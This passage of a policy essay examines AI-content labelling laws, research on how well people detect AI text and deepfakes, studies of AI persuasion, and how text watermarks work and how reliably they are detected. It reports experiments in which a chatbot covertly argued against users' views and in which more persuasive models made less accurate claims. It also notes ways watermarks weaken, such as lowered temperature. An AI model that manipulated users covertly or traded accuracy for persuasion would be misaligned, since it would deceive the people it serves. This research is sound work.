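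Nishith Desai Associates considers the narrower scope appropriate because it leaves out vast amounts of innocuous AI-assisted writing. The firm is not neutral, since it made submissions on the draft and thinks the ministry took up several of its suggestions. Freshfields defends the scope more modestly, noting that platforms' existing duties still apply to unlawful text. An article can still be defamatory even if nobody has to disclose that AI wrote it.

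### Recordings and statements

India's definition depends on the imitation of real people and events, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal. California's Senate Judiciary Committee similarly opened its 2024 analysis by stating that audio recordings, video recordings and still images "can be powerful evidence of the truth". The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) repeats this statement.

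One argument for treating text differently is that a photograph normally records something that happened in front of a camera, so people treat it as evidence even when they don't know who took it. Text is only someone's statement, and readers judge it partly by who wrote it. On this view, fake photographs and recordings undermine a kind of evidence that text doesn't provide.

Treating text differently also fits the plan California's legislators were following, which the Assembly committee described in three steps: label synthetic content, label genuine recordings, and make platforms display both labels. The second step is possible for photographs because a camera can sign each one when it takes it. The step has no obvious equivalent for text, since a keyboard can't verify that the person typing thought of the words.

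Companies had already accepted a similar distinction between text and other media. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would develop provenance or watermarking systems for AI-generated audio and visual content. The promise did not cover text, or audiovisual content that people could easily tell apart from reality.

The best reply is that text can also imitate, by passing as the work of someone who didn't write it. A fake review is presented as a customer's, and a fake public comment as a citizen's. The Senate committee itself listed text among the synthetic content that people could hardly tell from the real thing, and quoted a Brookings Institution passage on AI-generated reviews and comments. California's Government Code already had the term "digital content forgery", which covers text fabricated with the intent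 to mislead. In December 2024 the FBI warned that generative AI helps criminals create fictitious profiles on social media and dating sites, where much of the deception presumably happens in writing.

The reply is weak for a single forged letter, because the false signature deceives the reader, and a person can forge one without AI. Knowing that a model wrote the words would not show who sent them, so a way to verify the sender would help the reader more. The reply is stronger for a thousand reviews supposedly from different customers, because evidence that one model wrote them all would undermine the pretence. The argument from imitation therefore supports a stricter rule for realistic media, like South Korea's, more than it supports having no rule for text.

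### Assisted or generated?

A second argument is that when a text passes back and forth between a person and a model, any line between "assisted" and "generated" looks arbitrary. The closest official statement of this reasoning is in the EU Act's recitals, which defend the exemption for standard editing as proportionate.

The same difficulty arises with images and audio. The Indian trade association's examples of harmless editing were a colour-corrected photograph and an audio track with the noise removed. An earlier version of SB 942 required the detection tool to show which parts of a picture or recording AI had created or altered, but legislators deleted that requirement in August 2024.

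The problem is most acute with voice tools. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee in June 2026 that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. A label could misdescribe words they had composed themselves and reveal that they have a disability. The group asked for an exemption for audio-based assistive technology. Becker feared that bad actors would exploit an exemption, and instead amended SB 1000 so that the hidden disclosure would state whether the system was designed mainly as assistive technology. That might correct the impression that the speech is fake, but it seems to make the privacy problem worse.

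Still, the line between minor and larger edits is harder to draw for text. SB 1000 defined "minor modification" with a list of operations, including changes to brightness or contrast, resizing, cropping and noise removal. This works tolerably well because most of these operations rarely change what a picture shows. Prose has no comparable list. Deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a model can replace every adjective in a paragraph and leave its meaning almost intact.

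Some cases are still clear even though the boundary between human and AI writing is blurred. For example, 500 product reviews generated from one prompt are clearly AI-generated. The objection also applies less to machine-readable marks than to labels. A watermark can show that a model probably chose many of the words without implying that no person contributed. An "AI-generated" label can lead readers to think no person did, which is unfair to someone who wrote most of the piece.

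### When an editor takes responsibility

Defenders of the EU's exemption for reviewed text can argue that a label warns readers that the text may be unchecked. Once an editor has checked it and accepted responsibility, readers have someone to complain to or sue, and the use of AI matters no more than the choice of word processor. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check AI drafts properly.

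Another practical argument is that overusing labels could make them less useful. Nishith Desai Associates expects Indian platforms to label too much because unclear liability rules encourage caution, and thinks users will then stop noticing the labels. If every newspaper article that involved a chatbot carried a notice, the notice might not help readers identify the articles that most need scrutiny.

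One objection is that readers may care about AI use for reasons other than accuracy. A subscriber may be paying for a reporter's judgment, or may give less weight to an opinion column if no columnist formed the opinion. An editor's willingness to answer for errors doesn't address either concern.

Readers also cannot see whether the review took place. The Commission demands a substantive check by a competent person, and a published contact gives readers somewhere to ask, but an outside reader would still find it hard to distinguish a newsroom that verifies every claim from one that skims the copy. Becker made a related point in his statement on SB 1000, arguing that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. He concluded that the optional notice should be removed. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy disagreed, arguing that visible notices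 are the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from.

For publishers, the exemption may be too narrow. A small newsroom that lightly checks AI summaries of council meetings must either do a full factual review or print a label that readers could take as an admission of poor quality. I think the Commission has the stronger argument, since an unnoticed error in those summaries could mislead a town's residents.

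The argument's main weakness is that if editorial responsibility made the tool irrelevant, a carefully checked deepfake would not need a label either, yet the Act requires one. Treating the two differently makes sense only if fake recordings mislead people in a way that checked text does not, so the editorial argument depends on the argument from imitation.

### Compulsory labels and anonymous speech

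In the United States, a law that forces people to label what they publish raises a constitutional question. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous leaflets since *Talley v. California* (1960), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance requiring handbills to name the people responsible for them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court reasoned that an author's freedom to choose what a publication says includes the freedom to leave out their name.

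*McIntyre* does not settle whether the state can require a notice that AI helped write a leaflet, because the notice would not name the author. Its reasoning about an author's control over content could still apply, since the state would be making the author include a sentence they would rather omit. But the Court upheld disclaimers on certain political broadcasts in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), so a narrow disclosure rule for paid campaign advertising would be easier to defend than a general rule for anyone who posts AI-assisted prose.

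I found no sign that this objection determined how SB 942 treats text. TechNet's two letters and its floor alert focus on feasibility, reliability and the case for a federal standard, and none mentions free speech.

The AI rules that have failed on free speech grounds were mostly about media. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, vetoed SB 97, a 2024 bill on deepfakes in political advertising, citing First Amendment concerns. California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election media, failed in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. The law would have required a notice on parody in type as large as the largest text in the video, and the judge observed that this notice would fill the screen in Kohls's video. The court blocked most of the law in October 2024 and ruled against it on First Amendment grounds in August 2025. A companion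 law, AB 2655, failed because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The October 2024 order left in place a requirement for a spoken notice on audio-only material, which suggests that a modest disclosure requirement may survive even if an intrusive one doesn't.

So the objection applies to other media too, though it may be stronger for text. Unsigned writing is the classic form of anonymous political speech, and far more people write posts and letters than make videos. A mandatory label could also discourage people who use AI because they struggle to write in English, if they expect readers to dismiss labeled text.

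Most of these concerns are about making speakers label their own words. Requiring providers to embed a hidden mark leaves the author's visible message unchanged, and a text watermark that supports only a yes-or-no test can't contain a name. Text's limited capacity for hidden data therefore helps protect anonymity. But a provider that logs every answer with account details could trace an unsigned leaflet to the customer who requested it.

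## Does AI-generated text mislead people less than fake images, audio and video?

The argument from imitation assumes that fake recordings and pictures mislead people more than AI-written text does. Many specialists agree, but they see only a small difference. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from each medium on a seven-point scale. On average they gave video deepfakes 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57. For health misinformation they rated text highest, at 5.80, and the other media at about 5.1.

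Experiments give even less support to the assumption that text is less misleading. People are no better at recognising AI-written text than fake media, and are probably worse. A conversation with a chatbot can also change their opinions considerably. The best evidence for regulating media more strictly than text concerns harms that do not depend on deception. For example, fake intimate images hurt the person depicted even if every viewer knows they are fake.

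### Recognising AI output

Researchers usually test recognition by showing people a mixture of human and AI-generated items and asking which is which. If half the items are AI-generated, guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Those studies were too varied to pool, so the last column of the table counts the estimates whose entire margin of error is above 50%.

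| Medium | Pooled accuracy, research to 2024 (95% interval) | Estimates clearly above chance, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% (38–83%) | 3 of 3 |
| Video | 57% (48–67%) | Not reviewed |
| Images | 53% (42–65%) | 3 of 7 |
| Text | 52% (37–66%) | 2 of 24 |

Text comes last in both columns, but the intervals in the first column overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. The second column probably exaggerates the gap, because ten of the text studies had 20 or fewer judges, and with so few, even a very good score can have a wide margin of error. Two people who rate applications to a physical therapy programme identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written personal statements, yet their result does not count as clearly above chance.

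Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed posts to 765 people in the United States, India and Singapore, and to 20 students. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, participants scored 0.87 on social media posts containing only text and 2.83 on posts that combined text with pictures or video, often because the words and the picture did not match. They were also more receptive to AI-written text than to AI-generated visuals. The researchers made their images with Stable Diffusion, and newer image generators would probably narrow the gap. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) summarises a cross-country study by Frank and colleagues (2024), which found that people often did no better than chance on images, audio and text.

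Recent AI-generated video is hard to tell from real footage, but people still do somewhat better than guessing. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, some from Google's Veo 3. The participants were right 60% of the time. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a larger test, in which nearly 18,000 clips of crisis events were each judged by three reviewers. The reviewers correctly identified 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real ones. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 people, and found 56.1% accuracy.

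Audio ranks first in the table, but a cloned voice can still be convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites research in which listeners mistook a voice clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also cites other research in which people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time.

These averages hide large differences between readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased to disguise them. Most readers lack that experience, and someone reading alone can't rely on a majority vote. Still, recognition might improve as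 more people use chatbots daily.

People in laboratory tests are also told that some of what they see is artificial, which seldom happens in ordinary life. In a small experiment by Kober and colleagues that Ramos includes, 85% of judgments were right when participants knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot, and 52% when they did not. The accuracy figures for every medium may therefore be too high.

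### Mistaking the author and believing a falsehood

Failing to recognise AI output has different consequences in different media. Someone who mistakes a generated video of an explosion for real footage will believe that an explosion happened. Someone who thinks a reporter wrote an accurate AI-generated summary of a council meeting is mistaken about who wrote it but still learns what happened at the meeting.

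In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged whether texts were written by AI and whether they were true. They recognised truthful AI-written text as AI-written 44.6% of the time and correctly judged it to be true 65.8% of the time. For false AI-written text, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. Readers were therefore better at judging whether a text was true than whether AI wrote it, so recognition scores overstate how misleading AI-written text is.

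This reasoning fails when a text's value depends on its supposed author, as with a customer review. In a study by Froehnel and colleagues, also covered in Ramos's review, 151 online consumers told genuine restaurant reviews from AI-generated fakes with 53.2% accuracy. Prior knowledge wouldn't help them much, since they were reading the reviews to find out what the restaurant was like.

### How persuasive is AI-written text?

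Overall, older experiments suggest that AI-written messages persuade about as well as human ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found a pooled difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Equal persuasiveness may still be concerning, since a model can write thousands of messages for very little money.

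Live conversation with the newest models is more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to do research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test with professional canvassers, the AI was more than three times as effective at raising real donations for Save the Children.

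The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

A chatbot might persuade people with accurate facts, so persuading them does not always mean misleading them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to worry that persuasive chatbots also mislead. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

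The effects extend to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with an AI system about either a real petition or a neutral topic. Signing the petition required a real name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so the many studies that measure only stated opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do.

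All of these participants were paid to have a conversation that few would have started themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure what happens without that captive attention. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

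The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, these shifts would have changed the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Quiet persuasion had little effect largely because there were few opportunities for it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the group never came across a mention of basic income.

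This result suggests that covert political steering by a chatbot company is less dangerous than the survey experiments implied. It is less reassuring about people who can start the conversation, such as a campaign texting voters or a fraudster on a dating site. It also doesn't cover AI-written posts that reach readers who never open a chatbot.

*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 people from ten countries. It found that deepfakes heighten emotions, and that their effects on credibility and willingness to share depend on the viewer's media literacy. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found in three experiments that distortions in a deepfake's face or voice made its message less credible. This protection will weaken as generators improve.

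The chatbot experiments measure how far a chatbot's persistent arguing can change someone's opinion, while deepfake experiments mostly measure whether people believe and share a clip. The chatbot experiments also don't compare a fabricated video with a written version of the same claim, so comparing the two sets of results wouldn't show whether text or deepfakes mislead people more.

### What harm is on record?

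The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is one of the few sources with figures for financial losses. It counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which classified 22,364 complaints in 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

Voice-cloning scams in which a supposed relative calls in an emergency get much of the publicity but account for little of the AI-related losses. They cost victims just over $5 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, while AI-related investment fraud cost $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Business email fraud involving AI cost more than $30 million, but those losses can't be attributed to a single medium, because criminals can combine a chatbot's email in the chief executive's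 style with a phone call in a cloned voice.

The AI-related total depends on victims noticing the AI. A grandmother who hears her grandson's voice and then finds him safe at home knows that somebody faked the call. An employee who pays a false invoice after a fluent email has little reason to suspect a chatbot, so the complaint probably won't mention one. The total therefore probably misses more AI-written text than AI-made audio or video.

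Frauds that rely heavily on writing are common and cause large losses. In 2025 the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, and recorded losses of $3 billion from business email compromise and $929 million from romance and confidence fraud. It says cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion, typically start with a text message, a social media contact, an advertisement or a dating app, then move to a messaging service. Nobody knows how much of this writing came from a model. These frauds worked long before chatbots, and many criminals may still type their own messages, so iTnews goes too far when it suggests from the investment figures that most victims failed to recognise AI's role.

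Evidence on influence operations also doesn't show which medium does more damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI very likely contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfake fraud, and likely contributed to influence operations, where several sources describe state-linked groups using it to produce more content. Those judgments are about how often people use the tools and don't measure how many readers believed the output. They also put phishing and deepfakes in one category.

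Text and media differ most clearly with fake intimate images. A sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it whether or not viewers believe it, while a written description of the same scene would rarely have the same effect. The scoping review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* found large gaps in the evidence on how people commit this abuse, and noted that studies of deepfake recognition have mostly not been about abuse. This harm is a strong reason to ban certain pictures but a weaker reason to label pictures in general, because an "AI-generated" label would do little for the victim.

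### Do labels on text help readers?

Even if AI-written text often misleads people, a disclosure rule is useful only if disclosure changes how readers respond. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated the accuracy of news headlines or their willingness to share them. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. The AI label lowered ratings for true headlines as well as false ones, and for headlines that people had written.

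The second experiment showed that this was because readers assumed the label meant AI had chosen the subject and written everything unsupervised. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer made readers sceptical. This supports the EU's exemption for reviewed articles, since a label without that explanation would give readers the wrong idea of how they were written.

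*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar small effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who represent the public better than the usual paid volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. A label at the end naming ChatGPT as the author lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it. Participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI reacted less to the label. The survey ran in mid-2024, when only about 58% of people in Britain had heard of ChatGPT, so the effect may be smaller now.

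*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, readers' judgments of accuracy or their willingness to share the message. Readers ignoring the label does not explain this result, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

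The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative, which could explain why perceived accuracy did not fall as it did in the other two experiments. The researchers also chose obscure policies on which few people had firm views. Still, the result fits with the British finding that support for basic income did not change. Labels seem to make readers a little more doubtful about a text without making them resist its argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that labelling has not been shown to reduce manipulation.

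Labels also put honest writers at a disadvantage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also describes an experiment in which detailed notices on news stories led readers to check sources more often, but also to trust the news less and subscribe less, although they had said they preferred detail. Publishers therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use when disclosure is optional, and fraudsters will not disclose it anyway.

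Labelling only some AI-generated text may be worse than labelling all of it or none. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when readers thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Rules with many exemptions, like the EU's rule for published text, create such a mixture.

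### Do labels work better on images?

The evidence on labelling images is similar but slightly more favourable. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims the pictures illustrated. A label on a picture can correct the specific mistake of thinking that a camera recorded the scene, whereas a label on text does not show which sentence is wrong.

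The same experiment found two side effects. People became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures, as readers did with true headlines. They also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with pictures that people had made. The second effect matters because a genuine photograph can mislead too, for example when a picture of one flood is captioned as another, and it would never carry an AI label.

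## How does a text watermark work, and how much text does it need?

Labels make readers a little more doubtful and somewhat reduce trust in honest writers. Readers can't see a watermark, so it avoids both problems, but it is useful only if software can detect it. Detection is fairly easy in a long passage where the model had many words to choose from. It is much harder at 200 tokens, the length at which the EU's code starts to require a watermark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested Google's published method on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification* and detected only 39% of marked passages of that length. Their detector did little better than guessing on program code.

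### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 tokens or more, and at each step the model gives each token a raw score, or *logit*. Software turns the logits into probabilities, usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that needs one more adjective. "Overcast" and "grey" would both fit, while "sugary" almost certainly wouldn't. A random number normally determines which of the two plausible words appears, and most readers wouldn't mind either.

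A watermark changes where that random number comes from. The software hashes a secret key together with the last few tokens of the text and uses the result as a *seed*, the starting value for a random number generator, so the same key and tokens always produce the same "random" numbers. To anyone without the key, the word choices look like any others. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers from the finished text and check, without the language model, whether the words match them more often than they would by chance.

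Anthropic compares text watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but someone who knows the digits could tell from a record of the moves that they came from pi.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposes a scheme in which the seed randomly divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The division depends on the previous token, so it changes at every step. In the simplest version, the model may choose only green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green, someone writing without the key will choose a green token about half the time. Sixteen green tokens in a row would occur by chance only about once in 65,000 attempts, so a sentence or two would be enough to detect the watermark.

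This ban spoils the text whenever the right word is red. For instance, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but the rule would forbid it half the time. The researchers therefore recommend a softer rule, which adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones available.

With δ = 2, a green token's weight rises by a factor of about 7.4 compared with a red one. If the model was evenly split between a green word and a red word, it now picks the green one 88% of the time. If it was 99% sure of a red word, it still picks that word 93% of the time. The soft rule has most effect when the words are about equally suitable, but it also raises the chance of an unsuitable word in the second case from 1% to 7%.

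### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. It then calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count, which measures how much it normally varies by chance. The score z is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected in an unmarked text.

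In an unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high.

Now take a message of 40 tokens, perhaps 30 words, in which 26 are green. The share is the same 65%, but luck would produce 20 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so z is only about 1.9. Around 3% of unmarked messages would score at least that high. (The formula is an approximation that gets worse for short texts, and an exact count gives 4%.)

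Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which wrongly flags about 30 of every million unmarked texts. The 200-token passage exceeds this threshold, but the 40-token message does not. A provider could catch the message by lowering the threshold to 1.8, but it would then wrongly flag about 36,000 of every million unmarked messages. If 65% of its tokens are green, a text needs 178 tokens to reach a score of 4. Doubling the score at the same percentage takes four times as much text, because z grows with the square root of the length.

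These error rates assume that each token has an independent chance of being green, which may not hold when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name thirty times has thirty green tokens from one chance result. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

The researchers tested the soft rule on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, which continued news-like articles for 200 tokens. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, about 160 tokens were green on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the marked passages at z > 4 without flagging any unmarked ones. With δ = 1 it caught only 77%. The passages it missed were mostly ones where the model had little choice of next token. In one, the model reproduced a sports report it seemed to have memorised, and in another it wrote out a long string of dates and times.

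### A tournament between candidate words

Google's SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini, also starts from a seed, which it computes from the key and the last four tokens. But it leaves the logits alone. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a knockout tournament:

1. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
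2. The software draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and a likely word may fill several of the places.
3. The candidates meet in random pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round goes through. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.
4. The winners meet in new pairs and use their scores for the next round, until one token is left. That token goes into the text.

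The researchers generally use 30 rounds. Running all of them would take more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly.

A single round shows why this need not distort the text. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "overcast" 36% of the time and both are "grey" 16% of the time. In the remaining 48%, there is one of each, and the scores determine which is chosen. Each row in the table is equally likely.

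| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Chance that the winner has a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **60%** | **62%** |

On average, "overcast" still appears 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark. But the chosen word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for a word written without the key. The detector looks for that excess by recomputing the scores for every token and round and taking the mean, which should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a more elaborate detector on examples of marked and unmarked text, which performs better than the simple mean.

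They call a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities in this way *non-distortionary*. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark stronger but somewhat lowers text quality. Google chose the non-distortionary setting for Gemini.

The guarantee holds only on average over all possible seeds, and a real provider uses particular keys. If people ask the same question many times, the answers will be more alike than they would be without the watermark. Within one answer, the watermark would favor the same next tokens each time a phrase recurred, which can make the model repeat itself in a loop. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark when it has already used the same four preceding tokens in that answer, so repetitive writing contains less of the mark.

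### Why predictable text carries little signal

In the example above, the excess was 12 percentage points, or 0.12. For the first round of the tournament there is a simple formula for this signal:

signal = (1 − C) / 4

C is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent draws of the next token would be the same. For "overcast" and "grey", C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the formula gives 0.12. If only one answer is right, as in Anthropic's example "2 + 2 =", both draws always agree, so C is 1 and the signal is zero. Both candidates in the match are "4", so the scores cannot affect which token is chosen. C therefore measures entropy, and it gets closer to 1 as entropy falls.

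Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for how much text a detector needs. For a one-round watermark on unedited text, the number of tokens needed to catch 95% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones is about 3.9 divided by the square of the signal strength. The table applies the formula to passages in which every token offers the same kind of choice.

| The model's choice at each token | C | Signal | Tokens needed |
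|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely words | 0.10 | 0.225 | About 80 |
| Two words, 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 0.12 | About 270 |
| Two words, 95% and 5% | 0.905 | 0.024 | About 7,000 |
| One certain word | 1 | 0 | No length is enough |

Halving the average signal per token quadruples the amount of text the detector needs. Real text mixes predictable tokens with less predictable ones, so a long factual passage can still contain little signal. If three tokens in four are certain and the fourth is a 60/40 choice, the average signal is 0.03 and the detector needs about 4,400 tokens.

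More rounds reduce these figures because each round adds some evidence, but the gains shrink because each round also makes the likely winner more certain, which uses up some of the entropy. In the weather example, one round raises the average value of C from 0.52 to about 0.58, so the signal that the second round can add falls from 0.12 to about 0.106. Researchers care about this limit partly because of *complementary* watermarks, where two marks in the same text must share the same entropy. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) treats entropy as a limited supply that each round partly uses up.

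Better models may make the problem worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next token, and that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can also reduce entropy. The 2022 model in the green-list experiments was therefore probably easier to watermark than a modern chatbot. Users can also weaken the watermark by lowering a model's "temperature", which makes it stick to its most likely words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings from their defaults.

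### Does the watermark make the text worse?

Before Google introduced the watermark, it tested its effect on response quality with real users. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by less than 1%.

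This is strong evidence about ordinary chat, though Google ran the live test itself and published only the totals. Thumbs-up ratings are also a crude measure of quality, since a user may never notice that one line of a program is wrong.

Nemecek and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the open-source version of SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting. They used two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and generated three answers to each of 500 questions. One answer was watermarked, one was unmarked but used the same random seed, and one was unmarked and used a different seed. The third answer shows how much a model's writing varies between seeds without a watermark, which is the right comparison for a method that is supposed only to replace one source of randomness with another.

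They measured *perplexity*, a rough check on fluency based on how hard a text is for another language model to predict. The watermark changed it by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the random seed on Llama changed it by 1.5%. An AI judge that compared the answers without being told which was watermarked chose the watermarked one 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, close to an even split. Human judges might notice things that an AI judge misses, but together with Google's results, these findings make a visible loss of quality in prose unlikely.

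### Is 200 tokens enough?

The detection results from the same experiment were less encouraging. Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages, then counted how many marked ones it caught.

| Prose passage | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

At the EU code's 200-token threshold, the detector missed about six in ten marked passages, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a passage is unmarked. If someone checks 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked passages of 200 tokens, the detector flags 390 of the marked ones and 10 of the others, so nearly all of its flags are right. But of the 1,600 passages it doesn't flag, 610 (38%) are marked.

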